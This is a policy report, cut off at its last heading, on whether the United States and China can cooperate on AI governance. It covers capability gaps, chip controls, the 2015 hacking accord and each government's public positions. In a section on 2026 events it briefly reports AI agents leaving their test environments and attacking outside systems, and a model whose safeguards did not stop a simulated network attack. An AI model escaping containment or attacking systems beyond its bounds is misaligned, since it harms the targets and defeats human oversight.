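# Can the United States and China Cooperate on AI Governance? Public Statements, Closed-Door Positions and the Obstacles to Enforceable Rules

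## The two governments, the technology and the terms used

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies in the United States and China. AI governance is the body of laws, standards, tests and agreements by which governments and companies try to keep such systems safe and under human direction. Most of it is national, but some of the risks cross borders. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers works equally well from either country, and a safety rule that binds developers in only one country does not restrain developers in the other. An international rule on the most advanced AI therefore needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing, which are rivals in trade, military affairs and AI. Their officials first met to discuss AI risk in May 2024, and a summit between their presidents in May 2026 produced a new official dialogue on the subject.

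### Frontier models and the distance between them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and draft letters. Many now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, using tools and checking their results as they go. A current example is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

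Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the Chinese companies as a rotating cast of dozens. The names that recur are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

How far behind the Chinese models are depends a good deal on how the gap is measured. One measure is the number of months between a Chinese model and the first American model that did as well. The research group Epoch AI used its own index and found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, never less than four and at one point 14. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results in 2026. In May it put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model,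 released in June, about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest count, which is shorter. On December 3 the best Chinese model with published weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the American lead. A week earlier, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) had warned of a lag of up to nine months.

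Other measures compare scores, and these have produced the headlines about parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% for June, as reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. Later that month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) switched its index to harder and mostly private tests, and the leader's margin over the best open-weight model, again Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. By early December, no Chinese model was in the index's top ten, according to 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi 47.

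These figures conflict less than they seem to. When every good model answers nine in ten of a test's questions correctly, the test no longer distinguishes them, and an average over such tests shows near parity whatever the real difference is. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show this effect. The Chinese model scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but only 21.4% against 57.2% on a test of building working attacks from known software flaws. The small percentage gaps therefore probably deserve the least weight, and the other figures suggest a lag of three to nine months. This estimate applies to models the public can use. American companies also hold back stronger ones, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private.

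It is less clear whether the gap is now widening. China narrowed it earlier partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and American companies are trying to prevent this. 祁 suspects that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, is also widening the gap by speeding up whoever leads. Even so, a lag of months is short compared with the time diplomacy takes, and a limit that only American companies observed would not stop China from reaching today's capabilities soon.

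### Chips, export controls and open weights

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and running it for millions of users takes more. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. This gives the US government a degree of influence over the chip supply that the Chinese government lacks.

The US government's leverage comes from export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled goods, and a company that wants to ship one to a restricted destination must apply for a licence, which the department can refuse. Since October 2022 the controls on China have covered the most powerful AI chips, which the rules define by technical performance, and machines for making advanced chips. They also cover chips that foreign factories, including those in Taiwan, make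 with American technology. The department also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to it in 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to the agencies involved on both sides, notes that this status would make it awkward to bring the academy, one of China's stronger testing bodies, into talks with Americans.

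In mid-2026 the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to an AI model. Asia Society describes an order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 on the grounds that adversaries might trick it into ignoring its safeguards. By November Anthropic was offering the model's successor to all users.

The purpose of the chip controls has shifted between presidents. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes Biden's policy as an attempt to delay Chinese frontier development as far as possible. The Trump administration kept some of the restrictions but cared more about spreading American chips and models around the world, even where Chinese firms would be among the users. Ahmed lists the controls among the causes of China's lag, while 祁 says Chinese companies have come close to the American leaders with clearly less computing power, through better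 algorithms and more efficient training. These accounts are compatible, because a chip shortage can slow a company down and also push it to use computing power more efficiently. The two governments also disagree about whether talks on AI safety should cover chips.

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and an open-weight developer publishes them so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, alter and run the model. The strongest American models are closed, which means customers use them over the internet on the company's terms. Both countries have exceptions. Amazon, for instance, publishes the weights of its Ergo model, though Raschka puts it about six months behind the leading American models.

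Giving away an expensive model helps a newcomer gain users quickly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) points out that companies and governments can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems, which appeals to those who worry that a foreign supplier could cut them off. The Chinese state also wants wide adoption. Werbach has little doubt that it encouraged large firms such as Alibaba and Baidu to open their best models, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US Congress, treats open release as a national strategy that strengthens Chinese industry. Scarce chips may be another reason, since customers who run a model on their own systems supply the hardware.

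The main consequence for governance is that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. CAISI notes that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist trickery in ordinary use.

### Who handles AI diplomacy

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the official AI talks for the United States because they grew out of the trade negotiations, which President Trump had already put him in charge of. Asia Society says that the Treasury does not usually have a major role in AI and that Bessent's staff is small.

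Several White House offices also have a stake. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, played a large part in drafting an executive order of June 2, 2026. The order invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, for classified tests of their hacking ability. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, has worked mostly on promoting American AI. The State Department's arms control bureau could claim responsibility for the subject. The department's envoy for emerging technology helped lead the 2024 talks, but that post ended with the change of president.

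CAISI, the testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department. It has more expertise on frontier models than any other part of the government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. Its tasks include evaluating Chinese models, which makes it useful in talks with Beijing but also slightly suspect there. Its standing at home has been unsteady. According to Asia Society, the White House removed a new director in April after four days, and officials reportedly told the centre in June to pause publication of its evaluations. Two evaluations, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still came out in July.

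Bessent's counterpart in the trade negotiations is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also oversees finance. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI talks and sent its North American department to the 2024 meeting. The ministry relies on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and ranks too low to direct the agencies that run AI policy at home. Of those agencies, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, matters most to companies because they need its clearance to offer a public chatbot. The regulator's concerns go well beyond what Americans mean by AI safety and include the control of information.

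Communist Party bodies rank above the ministries. A party commission that includes Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, supervises the cyberspace regulator. Asia Society thinks warnings about AI sent through this channel probably reach the top leadership quickly. Another member of the leadership, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy through a second commission. Foreign negotiators may seldom meet either man. China has no close equivalent of CAISI. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutes, some of which test models. In both capitals, the people who understand frontier models tend not to be the people who can commit the government, which is itself an obstacle to cooperation.

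### What changed in 2026

AI risk was already being discussed in both countries. In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre issued the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. It covered loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Two developments made it harder to leave such risks to specialists.

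In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. CAISI's tests in July partly support the claim of a leap. The relevant test gives a model a flawed version of the engine that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, along with the official repair, and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, compared with 40.7% for the best publicly released American model in the same table. Because the test supplies a known flaw, it measures skill at exploiting flaws, not finding them.

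Chinese models could not match this in the summer, though they were no longer harmless. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, measured how far Moonshot's model could get in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded targets. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot had announced that anyone would soon be able to download it. Anthropic has since sold one underlying model in two forms, Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everybody, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations. A developer that publishes its model's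 weights cannot maintain this division.

The second development came over the summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and attacked outside systems. Until then, officials could treat an AI system acting outside its bounds as only a prediction. The problem had also arisen inside American companies, which made it difficult to describe as something only a rival or a criminal would cause.

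How much each event influenced each government is partly guesswork. The June order's focus on hacking is fairly direct evidence that the new cyber capabilities mattered to the American government. For China, the timing is only suggestive. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, a month after the Mythos announcement, and the results included a new official dialogue on AI.

### The vocabulary of the talks

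An official dialogue, or Track 1, is a meeting between government representatives acting in their official roles. The United States and China held their first on AI in Geneva in May 2024. An unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, scientists, company staff or former officials, who can speak more freely but cannot make commitments for their governments. The best known on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which senior Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements on lines that AI should not cross.

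After a closed meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own summary of what happened. The two sides do not have to agree on the text, and the omissions can be as informative as the contents. After the May 2026 summit, Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but Asia Society observed some weeks later that Washington had issued no parallel statement. A closed-door position is what a government's representatives say, offer or refuse in discussions not meant to be made public. Outsiders learn of it through leaks, memoirs and the recollections of people in the room, each with its own slant.

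Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but by the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration was using "super intelligence" for AI in general. A Voice of America headline in November shortened it to "SI". An American reference to talks on "super intelligence" therefore includes existing systems, and does not show that Washington has adopted researchers' fears about superintelligence.

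How much can the United States and China cooperate on frontier AI when each depends on the other's restraint and both are competing for the lead? And are their public statements a fair guide to what they would accept?

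## Degrees of cooperation, from talking to enforcement

In diplomacy, "cooperation" can mean anything from a cordial meeting to a treaty with inspectors. Scholars of international relations mostly start from a narrower definition. In *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of how states work together without a dominant power to organise them, Robert Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony and discord. In harmony, each government pursues its own interests without regard for the other, and the result happens to suit both. In cooperation, governments whose policies conflict, or might, adjust them to each other's actual or expected wishes, so that each comes to see the other's policy as helping it reach its own goals. Usually both adjust, though one may simply defer. In discord, neither tries to adjust, and each blames the other for obstructing its goals.

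Suppose that China and the United States each make their AI companies check whether a new model could help a terrorist build a weapon. If each does so to protect its own cities, the result is welcome, but it is harmony rather than cooperation. The two countries would be cooperating if one of them delayed a model because the other asked.

Under Keohane's definition, governments can cooperate without goodwill. One government can use threats to get another to adjust, and Keohane cites research on international crises and game experiments in which mixing threats with rewards worked better than persuasion and good example alone. Governments can also cooperate without negotiating, because one may change course in anticipation of what the other will want.

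### Six degrees

Cooperation can ask a little of governments or a great deal. The table runs from the least demanding form to the most.

| Degree | What changes in behaviour | Who would notice a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Officials exchange views or warnings; policy at home stays the same | The side whose call goes unanswered | The talks lapse |
| Parallel safety action | Each country reduces risks at home for its own reasons and shares some information | Regulators and researchers at home | Penalties under domestic law, if any; the other country has no promise to invoke |
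| Political pledge | Each government publicly accepts a limit on its conduct | Whoever happens to be watching, such as spies, companies or journalists | Embarrassment, and any retaliation the other side chooses |
| Binding agreement | Each government takes on a legal duty and brings its own rules into line | The same chance observers | A legal complaint, which a great power can often ignore |
| Verified agreement | Each government also opens sites, records or equipment to checks | Inspectors or monitoring devices | A finding that is hard to deny; the response is up to the other side |
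| Enforced agreement | Each government complies partly because cheating would cost more than it gained | Inspectors or monitoring devices | A penalty from an institution or from the other party |

Much of the argument over the AI talks that began in 2026 is about which degree of cooperation to aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo would settle for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and the theft of models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats both ideas as too ambitious for the next phase. The governments have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which are forms of communication. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*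 (Lonergan, 2026) classes them as voluntary confidence-building measures, with no verification or enforcement.

### Binding and enforceable

The order of the table is only approximate, because a commitment's legal force doesn't always match its practical force. A commitment is binding if breaking it would violate international law. It is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and punish the offender. Whether it is binding depends on the kind of document the governments sign, while enforceability depends on technology, intelligence gathering and power.

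The binding Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and they kept to the limits for about a decade, until Japan withdrew. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues for talking to Beijing without signing anything, cites the withdrawal as one way treaties fail. The other is for a government to stay in the treaty and cheat in secret. Both are more likely when compliance is hard to check and leaving has few consequences, and R Street thinks both conditions apply to AI. Still, a decade of restraint among naval rivals had some value, so the example is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion.

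Conversely, a government can use a credible threat to back a promise that has no legal force, as the United States did with China in 2015.

### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

Chinese hackers had been stealing trade secrets from American companies for years. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a large share of the thefts to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, and in May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five army officers. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for such hacking. By the end of the summer, as Xi Jinping was preparing for a state visit, newspapers were reporting that the administration would soon impose the sanctions.

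*A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, recounts that Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. Fortune (2015) reported that after an all-night meeting, the administration apparently shelved the sanctions to avoid overshadowing the visit. China had also quietly arrested a handful of hackers at American urging, according to a Washington Post story that Krebs on Security (2015) relayed.

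The presidents announced their accord on September 25, 2015. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) gives its central promise, that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same sentence in English, so the two sides agreed on what they had promised. They also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. The accord gave neither side a right to inspect anything and set no penalty. Three weeks later, Conventus Law (2015) noted that the governments had not released a more detailed document.

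The promise was also narrow. It did not cover spying for national security, and many secrets, such as the design of a navigation system, are useful to both an air force and a manufacturer. The word "knowingly" made it possible for a government to use hackers and deny its connection to them.

This was formally a political pledge with some provision for communication, but it was backed by more monitoring and pressure than many treaties are. Private security companies were already tracking Chinese hackers for their clients, and Obama kept the sanctions in reserve. In the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama asked, "Are words followed by actions?" and said his government would be watching.

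### What happened to the hacking

The main measurement comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye followed 72 groups it believed were based in China or working in China's interest. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, of which 182 hit American organisations.

FireEye published its monthly figures only as a chart, and readers took slightly different numbers from it. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) put the peak at just over 70 in September 2013 and the level just before the accord at 10. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gave more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016. Both readings show a fall of about 90%. The chart counts break-ins that were active in a given month, so a long one appears many times.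 Press reports often treated the figures as new attacks per month, but in that case a few months at 70 would exceed the total of 262.

FireEye could see only what its own services and sensors detected, but it had no commercial reason to find a decline. Its executives blamed the drop in Chinese hacking for that August's layoffs of about a tenth of the staff. The heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) also described a drop.

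The timing makes it hard to credit the accord for the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier, and was mostly over before the presidents met. FireEye noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. From September 2015 to June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor makers, although in several cases FireEye saw no data leave the network.

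One of three competing explanations is American pressure. The threat of sanctions accounts well for Meng's trip, the arrests and the dip before the visit. It cannot explain a decline that started in 2014, before Obama had signed the sanctions order, but the indictments of May 2014 might.

Another explanation is that Xi was reforming the army for reasons of his own. He was bringing scattered hacking units under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private profit. Some of the commercial hacking seems to have been this kind of misuse, since the 2014 indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build it a secret database. "They had already changed direction," FireEye's chief intelligence strategist told MIT Technology Review, which made the accord feasible. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think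 tank, told the magazine that China was keeping its word because it wanted a modern and less corrupt army.

In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016), who had doubted the accord, suggests that American exposure of the theft worked mainly by showing Xi what his own officers were doing.

Finally, the hackers may have gotten better at hiding. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may have planned all along to move the work from easily detected army units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. That would have caused a temporary lull while the new teams set up. This is hard to test because FireEye's data would look the same whether the hackers were avoiding detection or hacking less.

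### The relapse

By 2018 several security firms were reporting new Chinese attacks on American companies, but American officials found it hard to agree on whether China had broken the 2015 accord. In a March memorandum (Federal Register, 2018), President Trump cited Chinese break-ins as one of his grounds for tariffs. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, pointed out that the trade investigation behind that decision offered little evidence from after 2015. CNAS (2018), another Washington think tank, saw few intrusions that plainly broke the accord's exact terms, and suspected that the word "knowingly" in the accord had encouraged Beijing to distance itself from its hackers. In July the State Department was still "monitoring" the matter, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018).

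The doubts faded towards the end of the year. In November, Rob Joyce of the NSA said China was well beyond the bounds of the accord, though he added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was reached, the South China Morning Post reported. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that store other firms' data, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Announcing the charges, Rod Rosenstein called the hacking a violation of the 2015 commitment (U.S. Department of Justice, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

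So private firms and intelligence agencies noticed the breach, and indictments and tariffs followed. The people indicted will probably never stand trial, and the tariffs had several other grounds. This was a form of enforcement, but it was slow and not clearly tied to the breach. A clearer text would have helped, because much of the delay came from arguing over what the promise covered.

### Cooperation or harmony?

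If Xi would have reined in the army's hackers anyway, most of the fall in hacking was harmony rather than cooperation, and the accord recorded a change that had already happened. The timing favours this view, though less than it first seems to, because a decline that began just after the indictments could still have been a response to Washington. Keohane counts adjustment to another government's expected wishes as cooperation.

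Some evidence does suggest that China held back for America's sake. An internal FireEye study, described in Lawfare by one of the company's staff, found that attacks on Western genetic research fell dramatically after the accord. China's five-year plan gave that field high priority, so giving up the thefts would have been a sacrifice. Segal and Laskai add that Chinese hacking rose in Southeast Asia in 2015 while it fell in the United States. This is weaker evidence, since FireEye recorded a decline across 25 other countries, and much of the activity in China's neighbourhood looked like ordinary political spying. Commercial hacking returned as trade relations soured, which also suggests that the restraint had been partly a favour, though the Ministry of State Security may simply have finished its preparations.

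The most likely interpretation is that this was mostly harmony, with some real cooperation. The United States withheld sanctions it had prepared. China made some arrests and probably gave up some hacking it would otherwise have continued, though nobody outside Beijing can say how much.

### What did either side give up?

In 2015, President Obama said that his government did not spy for commercial gain, and President Xi said that China opposed such theft. By their own accounts, then, the promises they made that year did not require either country to change its behavior.

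In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a statement that China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes as brief and non-binding. If neither government had meant to hand that decision to a machine, this political pledge was a case of harmony, because it required neither to change its plans. Such statements may still reassure the other side, or they may be for show. Mishra (2024), in *From Competition to Cooperation*, recalls that early in their nuclear negotiations the United States and the Soviet Union made extreme proposals largely to put each other on the defensive.

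A treaty without inspection, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, has higher legal standing than the 2015 accord and may demand a great deal, but it constrains only the parties that choose to obey it. A government that cheats keeps its weapons, benefits from everyone else's restraint, and faces no consequences unless a spy or defector exposes it. The 2015 accord was stronger in this respect because security companies were watching for violations and sanctions could follow.

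Any step on AI, whatever its legal form, should be judged by what either side gave up. This requires estimating what each government would have done otherwise, which was hard in 2015 even with three years of monthly data. Useful evidence includes a measure that a government prepared and then dropped, as Washington did with its sanctions, or someone within the country who lost from the deal. Lewis thought that China as a whole lost little when commercial hacking declined, but that individual companies and army units suffered huge losses.

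## What each government says, signs and votes for in public

A government's public position on AI here includes its speeches and policy papers, the declarations it signs and its votes at the United Nations. Speeches are the weakest evidence. Signing a joint declaration is stronger evidence because the government has to accept wording that others helped to write, even if the declaration isn't binding. Recorded UN votes are stronger still, but there are few of them because the General Assembly usually adopts its AI resolutions by consensus, without a vote. Consensus shows only that no country objected strongly enough to force a vote.

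### China since 2023

Xi Jinping announced China's main statement on AI governance in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI governance as a common task of all countries and gives development and security equal weight. It proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk, which the party-run Global Times highlighted in its report. In passages that concern the rivalry with the United States, it demands "equal rights" to develop AI whatever a country's "size, strength or social system" and objects to "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, as quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The obvious target is the chip controls, which Washington has pressed its allies to join. China also wants companies that supply AI abroad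 to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to.

In July 2025 the ministry followed this with a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which calls AI "an international public good" and includes practical measures such as sharing threat information and preparing for emergencies. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI at the same Shanghai conference.

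Xi himself spoke at the conference a year later, saying in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026) that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it with the party leadership in January, but while discussing future technologies in general.

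It is unclear what Xi meant by "control". Arcesati notes that in Chinese AI policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she is not convinced that the leadership shares the worries of AI safety researchers. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks suggests that it might, since inherent risks could include flaws in the models themselves. But an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group considers the prominence of the subject significant. She says Chinese leaders used to mention safety late and briefly, and began to take it more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier, though she leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

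In the speech, Xi also called for open-source AI, but did not mention that this is hard to reconcile with keeping AI under control once a model's weights are public. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China concludes that Beijing is not ready to give up open release, though she expects stricter testing before release. Xi also asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American trade restrictions.

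His actual promises were all forms of aid. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. These will cost China money, but none of them limits what a Chinese AI company may build or publish.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang's proposal became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), reported that 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Eight more had joined by August. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese technical standards,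 lists 16 members in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). By November, a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua put membership at 38.

Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members of WAICO. The August list did not include the United States, Japan, India or any European Union country. China is the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier, so a strict rule on developing such models would seriously restrain only China. WAICO is therefore unlikely to adopt one.

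Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyzes the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, encouraging open-source projects, and helping members align their strategies, rules and technical standards. A council of all members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and companies and individuals may also contribute with the council's approval. Any member can leave on a year's notice. By Magliveras's account, WAICO has no power to inspect laboratories or penalize members that ignore a standard.

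The council is supposed to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, so 18 votes could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto, so China could lose a vote under these rules. He thinks the council might one day adopt binding rules on AI, but its listed functions don't require it to try.

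The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on November 6, 2026, and the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to do so. The ministry's spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and "capacity building" for the Global South, which means helping poorer countries acquire and use AI. He did not mention limits on the technology.

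This fits what most outside observers expect of WAICO. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, suggests that the organisation may help China more by winning it partners and a standing group of supporters at the UN than by shaping principles. Schaefer sees it as a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology, and wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining ground. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would attract little support without popular Chinese models, and notes that Moonshot's powerful Kimi K3 appeared just before the conference.

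### The United States under two presidents

American policy changed more in one year than China's did in three. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His administration sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and in September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which would bind the countries that ratify it. According to Magliveras, none had done so as of August 2026. The administration was tightening chip controls on China throughout, so its support for international rules did not mean it treated Beijing as a partner.

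President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three weeks later his vice president, J.D. Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and the United States refused to sign the summit's closing statement. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is chiefly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology to allies, though it also includes government testing of frontier models for threats to national security. Its section on diplomacy treats international bodies mainly as places where the United States must counter Chinese influence.

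At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. He repeated this position in New Delhi in February 2026, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) also praises Vance's shift from safety to opportunity.

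On a strict reading, he was objecting to rules made by international organisations. Brookings noted in its review of the summit that, in the same speech, he called regulatory and other policy frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one. He also did not rule out a deal between the United States and China, and in the autumn Trump spoke of limits agreed with Beijing. After the speech, the United States endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China and about 90 other countries and organisations.

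### The Carolina Principles

In September 2026 the United States, which held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies that year, proposed its own text, the Carolina Principles. Ministers adopted it at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and the American commerce secretary said that every G20 member had endorsed it. China and Russia are both members.

The G20's official text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, says governments should apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate", so that a medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine. It also says they should use new rules to fill gaps and consider the drawbacks of adopting a technology late. Press coverage described a stronger commitment. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to avoid creating new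 regulatory bodies for AI, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) made the same claim in its headline, but no clause in the principles tells governments not to set up a regulator.

China signed the accompanying ministerial statement, G20 (2026), even though some passages fit poorly with its vetting of public chatbots. One affirms that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through free competition. But the principles are non-binding and each country can apply them flexibly, so China gave up little by agreeing. Neither the statement nor the principles mention frontier models or loss of control. Both call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, and Beijing had made respect for sovereignty a principle of its own initiative three years earlier.

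### Who signed and who voted

The table covers the main civilian texts since 2023.

| Text | United States | China | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Frontier models could cause serious harm; countries should study the risks together |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Sponsored | Co-sponsored | Safe and trustworthy AI for development; adopted by consensus |
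| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Governments should identify the point at which a frontier model's risks become severe |
| General Assembly resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Sponsored | Help for developing countries to build and use AI; adopted by consensus |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Binding duties to protect human rights when using AI |
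| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Did not force a vote | Supported | Creates a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI |
| Appointment of the panel's members, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour | Names 40 experts |
| Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Wider access to AI and its benefits |
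| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Not a member | Founder and host | Cooperation and training; no inspection |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Proposed | Endorsed | Use existing rules where possible; keep policy national |

Resolution 79/325 (2025) set the terms for the two UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research on the technology's capabilities and risks, and it can only publish reports. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments, first held in July 2026. The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 but voted against the appointment of the panel's members six months later. The vote was 117 to 2, and Paraguay cast the only other no vote. This is the clearest disagreement between the United States and China in the whole record.

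### Does China want rules while America does not?

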